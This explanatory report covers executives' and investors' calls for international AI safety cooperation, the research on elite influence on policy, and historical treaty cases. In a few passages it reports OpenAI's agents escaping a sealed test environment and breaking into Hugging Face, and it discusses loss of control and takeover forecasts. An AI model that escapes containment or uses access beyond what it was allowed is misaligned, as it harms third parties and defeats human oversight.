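# Investors and Business Leaders Calling for International Cooperation on AI Safety, and Their Influence on Policy

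## Who makes these calls, what they ask for and what counts as a result

Since about 2015, investors and company heads have publicly asked governments to cooperate across borders on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some run the companies that build the technology, some own shares in those companies, and others have no particular stake in it. Their requests range from a hotline between capitals to a binding treaty. Governments have since held meetings, collected voluntary pledges and passed some laws, but it is often hard to tell whether the calls influenced these actions.

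At the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, asked governments to set safeguards on the technology both companies sell. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, spoke by video link. France convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). A day earlier, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

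OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for rules on their own products, which companies do not often do, but they could have slowed down without anyone's permission. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made this objection to the Council: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), both companies had released new models in the short time since they first called for slower development.

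Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from earlier that month, Amodei (2026) argued for involving governments because a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage, and because some agreements between rivals are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally keeps rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei's argument is reasonable, but a company that mainly wanted its competitors restrained would make the same one.

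### The risks in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count changes as AI improves. Frontier companies are the ones that build them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects models from around the world, including open models that anyone can download, to approach today's frontier (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wants frontier safety law to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories.

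Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. The systems need not be malicious or conscious. A related term, misalignment, describes a model that pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or set boundaries. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their sealed test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, Stanciuc reported. This was misalignment, but it fell well short of a lasting loss of control. Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Much of the urgency in the essay depends on this personal forecast.

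Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. The two companies disagree about whether it has begun. Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, a few days after Lehane wrote that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today." Much of the disagreement is about definitions, since Lehane meant AI systems that drive successive generations of AI independently, while Amodei counted AI's growing share in building the next model. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, according to the company's own figure, reported by Fortune (2026). That figure measures effort, not how much of the progress came from AI. Any agreement to limit recursive self-improvement would have to define when it begins.

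Concern about the risks of AI improving itself predates the 2026 calls. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper, cited OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as developers whose safety policies addressed these risks.

AI safety needs international cooperation partly because failures can cross borders, as an attack over the internet does, and because models and expertise also move between countries. Competition also makes it harder for a country to act alone, since one that slows its own companies may lose the lead to one that does not. Trump takes this as a reason not to regulate. Amodei starts from the same rivalry and concludes that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China." ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes that line alongside his demand that the US keep restricting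 China's access to advanced chips. A single country can still do a good deal, including testing and incident reporting, and Lehane argues that the US needs credible standards at home before it can lead abroad.

### Four kinds of caller

Elite opinion, the publicly stated views of people with unusual wealth, office or standing, comes from people with quite different interests.

A financier has no special stake in AI if their fortune depends on the technology no more than the wider stock market does. Such a person gains little from a new rule and loses little from a slowdown, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their call for cooperation. But someone outside the AI companies mostly has to rely on what insiders and researchers report.

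A shareholder in an AI company who calls for slower development is more believable because the delay may postpone profits and cost them money. But a rule that burdens rivals or newcomers more heavily could raise the value of their shares. Venture investors are hard to classify without knowing what they own. For example, Albert Wenger, who argued for a negotiated slowdown with China in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, would count as a shareholder if he had invested in frontier AI companies and as a financier if he had not.

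Among the people making these calls, chief executives of AI companies know the most, have the most money at stake and can act without waiting for a government. They also have conflicting interests. Anthropic has argued that the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping evasion of export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad, and by stopping Chinese developers from copying the capabilities of American models. The company adds that such a lead would help it engage Chinese experts on safety. That may be true, but Anthropic would also share in the lead.

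Critics of such appeals suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain. Amodei acknowledges that he has faced this accusation. Lehane's proposal is some evidence against it, because the proposal would place duties on the largest developers and spare startups, while capture would more often do the reverse. But a big company can still benefit from a rule that matches what it already does. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside assessors work inside the company and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. Delangue's interests are different, because Hugging Face depends on people being free to share models.

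Donors who fund safety work have a stake in being right and in the standing of the research groups and campaigns they support, which rises when officials take the danger seriously. They earn nothing from regulation as donors, but a donor who is also a shareholder has a shareholder's interests too.

### What they ask for

News reports tend to describe very different requests as "calls for regulation." Of these, sharing information requires the least from a government. Altman told the UN Security Council that the world needs rapid incident reporting and secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rival states can do this while still competing. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described tentative American outreach to China that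 included a possible hotline.

Common standards would require more cooperation, because governments would have to agree on what to test and what counts as a safe result. Altman wants standards that let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Amodei asked for common tests covering loss of control and misuse. In July 2026 Altman also proposed a US-led forum that would give countries and companies that follow its rules access to the technology (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Access would give other countries a reason to join, and would presumably also bring American companies customers.

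An inspection agency would itself carry out verification, which means using inspection, monitoring or technical means to establish whether a company or state is keeping to an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. OpenAI moved some way toward the idea in May 2026, when it backed a global body for AI safety, standards and oversight, with the US as leader and China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei's embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with the same kind of access as employees, would do similar work inside a single company. His essay compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

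A coordinated slowdown asks companies or states to give up speed. Amodei calls the aim pacing: deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Wenger's version is cruder and easier to count. The US and China would agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers could be built, on the theory that recursive self-improvement needs enormous amounts of added computing power. Inspectors can find a data center far more easily than they can measure a rate of progress, though better software could get more out of the same buildings. About 1,337 employees of AI companies made a more cautious request. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that their statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They wanted a slowdown to be possible and left open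 when anyone should use it.

A treaty could turn any of these requests into a legal duty between states. For example, Amodei asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons. They could do that in a treaty or in a joint declaration with no legal force.

### A scale of results

Five steps, ordered roughly by how firmly they bind anyone, cover what can follow a call:

1. Press attention: news outlets report the call and people discuss it.
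2. A place on an official agenda: a government, legislature or international body takes up the problem in a meeting, hearing or inquiry. Agenda setting is the process by which some problems get the attention of decision makers and others do not.
3. A voluntary commitment or declaration: a company or state makes a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce.
4. Binding national law: a legislature or regulator creates a legal duty within its own territory. Laws of US states and of the European Union belong here too.
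5. A binding international agreement: states accept legal duties toward one another, as they did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The Security Council meeting was a step 2 result. Six days later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is a step 3 result because it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires model builders to disclose how they manage risk, is a step 4 result. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI published a safety framework in response to the act.

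The steps describe legal form, which is only a rough guide to how much changes in practice. A promise that companies keep may do more than a law that nobody enforces. A call can also produce a result that falls short of what it asked for. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for binding technical tests for frontier models, following the example of the US aviation regulator. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the September accord as leaving the companies to police themselves.

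### Did the call cause it?

When a government acts after an appeal, the appeal may have had little to do with it. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, could have prompted both the executives' speeches and the governments' interest. Governments can also influence the appeals, and France had already scheduled the Council meeting before anyone spoke at it. Four kinds of evidence help show whether an appeal had an effect, but none is enough alone.

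Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but it is better for ruling out causes than proving them. The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), so the appeals made in 2026 did not put AI on its agenda. They might still have helped turn the discussion toward loss of control. Similarly, OpenAI endorsed four California bills on September 9, 2026, after the legislature had passed them, so its endorsement could have influenced the governor's decision to sign but not the legislature's votes.

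Officials' own accounts can show what they were thinking. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right," ABC News reported. His remark is evidence that a senior official listened, but only weak evidence that British policy changed as a result, since a minister may cite a famous guest to support a position the government already held. Internal records and later testimony are stronger evidence than courtesies in a public meeting, and an official's account is stronger evidence than one from the person calling for cooperation.

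Wording can also be evidence of influence. If an unusual phrase or mechanism from a call appears in the official text, someone probably carried it over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that the White House accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but this is his own reading, and he had made the call. A general reference to audits would be weak evidence of his influence, because OpenAI and several state legislatures had also been discussing independent audits. A provision for outside assessors with employee-like access would be much stronger evidence.

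The hardest test is to compare these calls with ones that failed, partly because people forget the failures. In July 2023 Jack Clark told the same Council that the big technology companies could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems, and asked for work on ways to test them (Lederer, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, 2023). Amodei, from the same company as Clark, made a similar request to the Council three years later. If governments do more this time, the request is unlikely to be the reason. By then the models had become more capable, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the heads of two competing firms were making the case together.

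## What research finds about elite influence on policy

Political scientists have long studied whether rich people and businesses get what they want from governments. Most of their evidence comes from American domestic policy in the last decades of the twentieth century, and little of it concerns public appeals by named people. It still helps in judging the AI appeals, because it gives some idea of how often governments change policy at all and how easily someone who merely agrees with a decision can be mistaken for its cause.

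### How a problem gets onto the agenda

The best-known account of agenda setting is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. In the late 1970s, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation in and around the US federal government, asking what occupied them and why. He concluded that a new policy becomes likely when, at the same time, officials recognize a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and political conditions are favorable.

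Problems, proposals and political conditions can each develop without the others. Officials live with many bad conditions without treating them as problems, often until a disaster or a striking statistic changes that. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an event of this kind. Proposals usually come from specialists, who circulate and revise them for years before anyone in power takes an interest. Political conditions depend on elections, changes of government and the public mood. Kingdon called the brief period when all three are favorable a policy window. He used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who wait for such a window and spend their own time and reputation on a favorite proposal.

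Altman and Amodei fit the description of policy entrepreneurs fairly well. In Kingdon's account, though, entrepreneurs seldom create the opportunity for a new policy. They attach their proposal to a problem that others have just noticed, so a government might adopt embedded evaluators, for example, instead of another measure. Such influence would affect a policy's content more than its timing.

Kingdon also described a slow "softening up," in which years of speeches, papers and hearings get officials used to an idea. Clark's 2023 request to the Security Council for work on testing AI systems may have helped prepare officials in this way for Amodei's request in 2026. If so, failed calls are a less reliable comparison than they seem, because some may only have been early.

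The theory is hard to disprove because, once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political moment that preceded it. The theory also describes only a single government. A slowdown agreed between the US and China would need policy windows to open in both countries at the same time, and their political calendars differ.

Kingdon explains when governments act, but says less about who benefits. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines that question through the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules govern whether one company may buy another against its managers' wishes. They affect jobs and fortunes, but voters rarely follow the subject, so political parties mostly left it alone and organized managers largely got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributed the managers' success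 to their lobbying capacity and to the deference of legislators, who assumed that managers understood the matter better than they did. He gave campaign donations much less weight. When the public starts paying attention, as it did with executive pay, politicians have a reason to defy business, and its advantage shrinks.

By this reasoning, a chief executive who warns the Security Council about losing control of AI gives up some of the usual advantages of business, because the warning draws public attention to the subject. But the public will probably have lost interest by the time officials have to define a dangerous capability or decide what an auditor may see, and few people outside the companies know enough to argue about such details. Companies could therefore have a good deal of influence over the content of AI regulation, but limited influence over whether governments regulate AI at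 all.

### Do affluent Americans get their way?

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to measure the political influence of the well-off. They used 1,779 cases from 1981 to 2002 in which a national survey had asked Americans whether they favored or opposed a specific change in federal policy. Gilens used the answers to estimate support for each change at different income levels. Respondents at the 50th income percentile represented average citizens, while those at the 90th, who earn more than nine-tenths of the population, represented economic elites. He and his assistants then searched news reports and government records to see whether each change took effect within four years.

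Gilens and Page also scored the positions of organized interest groups, such as business associations and unions. For each proposal, they compared the number of powerful groups in favor with the number against, counting a group with a lukewarm position as half. They took logarithms of the counts, so each additional group on a side added less than the one before.

When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens alone, public support for a policy predicted its adoption quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. The coefficient is roughly how much the chance of adoption rises as support goes from its lowest level in the data to its highest. For the affluent alone, it was 0.81. Gilens and Page then put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into a single regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03,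 which is indistinguishable from zero. For the affluent it was still 0.76, and for interest groups it was 0.56.

With the other groups held neutral, the model's predicted adoption rate was about 18 percent when one in five affluent people favored a change and about 45 percent when four in five did. For average citizens, the predicted rate stayed near 30 percent whether few or most of them were in favor. Even proposals with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups passed only about 56 percent of the time.

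Some news outlets took the result to mean that the US was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not concluded that. Their model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a proposal is adopted. They also studied only issues that pollsters had asked about, so their data largely omit the obscure issues on which Culpepper would expect business to be most successful.

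The critics' main complaint is that rich and middle-income people usually want the same policies, which leaves few cases that can show whose preferences the government follows. Across the 1,779 cases, support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Gilens and Page estimate that the true figure is 0.78 after correcting for survey error.

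Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20 percent of trials, the estimated coefficient for average citizens was near zero. Gilens objects that Bashir kept only about one in twenty of the simulated datasets, those in which each group's preferences, taken alone, predicted outcomes about as well as in the real data. This is a good objection, because datasets chosen for their similarity to the real one will tend to give the same result. When that filter and one other step were removed, the misleading result appeared in fewer than 1 percent of trials.

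Bashir's other argument is simpler and does not depend on the disputed simulation. He counted 185 cases in which most middle-income people wanted one outcome and most affluent people wanted the other. The middle-income majority got its way in 47 percent of them.

*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) compares the preferences of the rich and the middle class on 1,779 policy proposals over 22 years. Majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of them, or 89.6 percent. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times (53 percent) and the middle class 87 times, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich favored and 26 percent of those that only the middle class favored.

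Gilens and Page measured how strongly each group supported a proposal as well as which side its majority took, so this finding does not quite contradict theirs. Branham and colleagues found that when both groups favored a change, it was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the rich supported it more strongly. Affluent people may therefore influence which popular proposals pass, even though they lose about half the time when the two majorities disagree.

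Gilens and Enns also disagreed about how much the remaining inequality matters. Peter Enns had argued that middle-income Americans do not revolt at the polls because policy usually matches their preferences anyway. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answered that getting the policy one wants is different from having influence over it. He argued that average citizens often win because they happen to agree with people who have power. He also concluded that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income Americans to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the data. If middle-income Americans had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of the total, would have been different.

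Gilens is right to distinguish agreeing with a policy from influencing it, and the same distinction applies to chief executives who ask for something a government already plans to do.

Enns went further in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (2026), which examined a second method Gilens had used. This method kept only the proposals on which support among the rich and the poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. It seems sensible because it removes proposals that both groups supported to a similar degree. Among the 723 proposals that remained, support among the rich predicted adoption and support among the poor did not.

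The analysis goes wrong because it combines proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did with proposals that the poor liked more. Within each set, a proposal was more likely to pass if more poor people supported it. But proposals in the first set passed more often overall, and by construction they tended to have less support among the poor. When Gilens pooled the two sets, this difference between them offset the pattern within each, and the link between poor people's support and policy disappeared. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups can vanish when the groups are combined.

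Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which the rich and the poor had exactly equal influence. When he applied the method to them, the coefficient was 0.49 for the rich and about zero for the poor, almost the same as Gilens had found in the real data. After Enns corrected for the paradox, the coefficients in the real data were 0.31 for the rich and 0.33 for the poor. He does not claim that this shows equal influence, because the two groups' preferences are so similar that the corrected method would show influence for both even if only one had any. He concludes that Gilens's data cannot show which income group the government follows, and that the 2014 regression cannot either, because its result depends heavily on the assumed amount of survey error.

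In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) examined 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent, partly because it neglected political parties.

The dispute is of limited use for understanding AI executives because the "economic elites" in it are not very rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could have had a family income at about that percentile in 2022. Gilens and Page defended their choice with a 2011 survey of 13 policy questions, in which the opinions of the top 2 percent of earners were much closer to those of the top 10 percent than to those of the average respondent. They inferred that the truly wealthy have even more influence than their estimates suggest. Enns considers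 the affluent a poor stand-in for the superrich, some of whose political networks can require annual donations larger than such a family's income. He thinks the superrich probably do have undue influence, but for other reasons.

None of this research tests whether an appeal changes policy. The affluent respondents gave their opinions privately to a pollster, and most of them presumably did nothing further. Altman, by contrast, can speak to presidents, and his company can itself do what it asks for. Even if a study found that average opinion at the 90th percentile had no influence, someone like Altman could still have a great deal.

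### What money buys in Washington

Lobbying is closer to what AI executives do, because lobbyists ask officials for particular decisions. It is hard to study because people remember the dramatic successes. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues avoided this problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by following 98 randomly selected issues, regardless of outcome.

Between 1999 and 2002, Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. To choose which issues to study, they drew a random sample of organizations from legally required lobbying reports, weighted toward the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The issues ranged from trade relations with China to what clinical social workers could charge for treating patients in nursing homes. The researchers tracked each issue for about four years.

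Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. When policy did change, it tended to change substantially.

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper by the same team, describes a lobbying campaign that failed despite having plenty of money and no organized opposition. Telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported them, including consumer organizations. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and let it wait. Supporters then attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next session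 the budget surplus was gone and, in Kingdon's terms, the window for repeal had closed, even though the campaigners had both a problem and a proposal.

Money made less difference than one might expect because both sides usually had some. Poorer citizen groups often worked alongside rich companies, and a large effort by one side tended to provoke a large effort by the other. Banks, for instance, spent years trying to stop credit unions from taking on more customers, but they kept losing to the credit unions, which were popular with the public and had a friendly federal regulator.

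Like that regulator, about 40 percent of the advocates in the study were themselves government officials, pushing for an outcome alongside the lobbyists. Leech and colleagues describe such allies as perhaps the most valuable resource in Washington. Lobbyists mostly worked with officials who already shared their goal, supplying research and publicity, and spent less effort on converting opponents. If AI executives work the same way, the officials who praise them, as Ed Miliband did at the Security Council, will often have agreed with them beforehand.

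Spending may matter more earlier, when Congress is deciding which issues to consider. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that money did not win policy fights but did secure a part in them, while issues that concern the poor were missing from the congressional agenda. If the same holds for calls for cooperation on AI, a wealthy caller would get attention and a hearing fairly easily, but a law would be much harder to get.

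The bias toward existing policy favors opponents of a treaty limiting frontier AI. No such treaty exists, so they only have to prevent change. Supporters of a binding agreement need policy to change, and attempts to change it usually fail, even when wealthy people back them.

Baumgartner and colleagues say their sample undercounts work aimed at the courts and regulatory agencies, where much AI policy is made. The study measured budgets, staff, members and donations, which don't capture the fame of a chief executive or exclusive knowledge of a new technology. Its interviews ended in 2002, eight years before super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums, entered American elections.

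### From domestic bills to treaties

Nearly all of this evidence concerns decisions that one government can make alone. A treaty also needs the consent of other states, which American donors and lobbyists can do little to secure, and US ratification requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can sign a declaration or voluntary accord without a vote in Congress. The obstacles that stopped the telephone tax bill are therefore more relevant to binding agreements than to pledges.

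There are some signs that elites get their way more often in foreign policy. Gilens and Page cite a 2005 study by Lawrence Jacobs and Page, which found that the general public may have little or no influence on US foreign policy once the preferences of business leaders and other elites are taken into account. Some of the victories for the affluent in Gilens's data also concern relations with other countries. Bashir notes that middle-income people often opposed foreign aid much more than the affluent did, and that the government kept providing it. At least nine survey questions concerned the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the dataset counts each as a separate victory for the affluent, although the agreement was a single decision.

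Trade agreements like these open markets, and the other parties generally want to sign. An agreement to limit AI development would require rival states to accept verification and give up something that each regards as a source of power. Support from American business leaders might help a president who already wanted such an agreement, but it would do much less to persuade the Chinese government.

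### Evidence about AI

Research on AI policy is newer and uses different methods. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how.

Experts named agenda setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over the information that reaches officials. Seven pointed to the media, and seven to the status of people in the industry, which can lead officials to defer to them much as legislators deferred to the managers Culpepper studied. A chief executive's speech at the UN could influence policy through several of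 these channels at once.

The experts mainly worried that capture would leave the US with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. An executive who calls for a binding treaty is at least asking for regulation, whatever rules the company would prefer in practice. The interviews show how informed people believe influence works, but not how often it succeeds, because Wei and colleagues did not compare companies' requests with what governments then did. The 17 experts may also share mistaken impressions, since they follow the same debates.

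Critics argue that talk of existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, draws attention away from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems. If they are right, a successful appeal about losing control of AI could lead to rules that favor preventing future catastrophe over reducing present harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. In one version of the charge, the warnings do this by increasing excitement about AI and investment in it. The causation may run the other way, with ChatGPT attracting the investment and the investment prompting the warnings. Even if the warnings did attract money, that would not mean anyone cared less about discrimination. The paper takes more seriously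 the possibility that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could divert attention from present harms.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how news headlines about AI affect ordinary people's concerns. The 10,800 participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. People were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

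This is good evidence against the idea that one worry pushes out another in a person's mind. Institutions may behave differently, because a legislative committee has limited hearings and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to official agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social and environmental harms. To test that, researchers would have to follow budgets and committee schedules over several years.

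Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not its source, so their experiments provide little evidence on whether Altman's name adds to a warning's effect. To find out, researchers would need to give several groups the same text, attributed to a chief executive for one group, to a scientist with no ties to the industry for another and to nobody for a third, and then ask about a particular law or treaty. Some readers might trust an insider who speaks against an apparent interest, while others might suspect a sales pitch.

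Even a large effect on public opinion would not necessarily change policy. Participants in a survey experiment answer within minutes of reading a headline, while a treaty can take years to negotiate, and people may favor a treaty without voting on that basis. In the cases Gilens and Page studied, the government adopted changes favored by 80 percent of the public only about 43 percent of the time.

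## Financiers and industrialists in earlier international agreements, 1946 to 2019

There are too few treaties to measure wealthy people's influence on them with the kind of statistics Gilens and Page applied to American policy, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling atomic energy, which failed. Three later efforts went better: a conference of scientists, a treaty to protect the ozone layer and a reserve of nuclear fuel. The four cases are not a random sample, and the credit businesspeople deserve for the last three varies a lot.

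### Bernard Baruch and the control of atomic energy

Governments had agreed to discuss international control of atomic energy before Baruch became involved. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission in December 1945, and the General Assembly created it a month later without a dissenting vote. In March 1946 President Harry Truman chose Baruch, who had advised presidents since the First World War, to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch therefore spoke for a government, unlike the executives who addressed the Security Council in 2026.

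Truman seems to have picked Baruch largely to reassure Congress. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study written for the House of Representatives, reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, Baruch assured the committee in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosure of secrets without safeguards.

The government already had a plan from two groups, one led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and the other by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking behind it. Most of the steps needed to fuel a power plant are also steps toward a bomb, so the groups doubted that inspectors alone could prevent cheating. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous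 plant, so anyone else operating one would obviously be breaking the rules.

The planners estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that time to respond, by going to war if necessary. The plan did not mention punishment. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the planners left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

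Baruch thought this was only a warning system. He wanted specific penalties for violations that the five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the Commission on June 14, Baruch (1946) argued that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That would leave too little time for a long debate.

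Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe two other changes Baruch made. He left mining and refining to private industry, under inspection or license. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed valuable secrets before the United States gave up much in return.

Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed the penalties. Baruch kept pressing the secretary of state and eventually won Truman's approval. When a reporter asked about the veto six days after the speech, Truman said he endorsed "all the provisions which are in it," according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1946). Baruch's main personal stake seems to have been his reputation. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report, and Truman later recalled that Baruch craved public recognition.

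On June 19 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. Methods of checking compliance would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so each side was now asking the other to take the larger risk first. The United States had about seven bombs in January 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe note, and it was relying on them more as it sent its soldiers home.

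The two delegations spent much of their effort arguing over the veto, which may not have mattered. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse anyway, and the other countries could still respond as they saw fit, including by war. Wu cites a former State Department official, Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought Baruch's position had given the Soviets the wrong reason to oppose the plan, because it moved the argument away from how to control atomic energy.

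At the end of December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. Baruch resigned a few days later. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the Council sent the problem back to the Commission. The Soviets vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports in 1948 and tested their own bomb in August 1949. The UN suspended the talks that November.

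Softer terms would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position did shift somewhat. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The next month, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But that may have been an attempt to look reasonable. In the same period a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined," meaning that it had more than enough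 causes.

The Baruch Plan reached only step 2 of the five-step scale, a place on an official agenda, and atomic energy was already on that agenda before Baruch became involved. He greatly influenced the US proposal but had very little effect on what the world did.

### Cyrus Eaton and the Pugwash conferences

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, also signed by Albert Einstein, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the nuclear danger. The organizers planned to meet in Delhi in December 1956 but canceled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, according to The Caravan's *Editor's Pick*. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who lived in Ohio, had offered to pay for a conference if the scientists came to his birthplace, the fishing village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, according to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*. Twenty-two scientists, some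 of them Soviet, met there in July 1957, and the conferences have kept the village's name.

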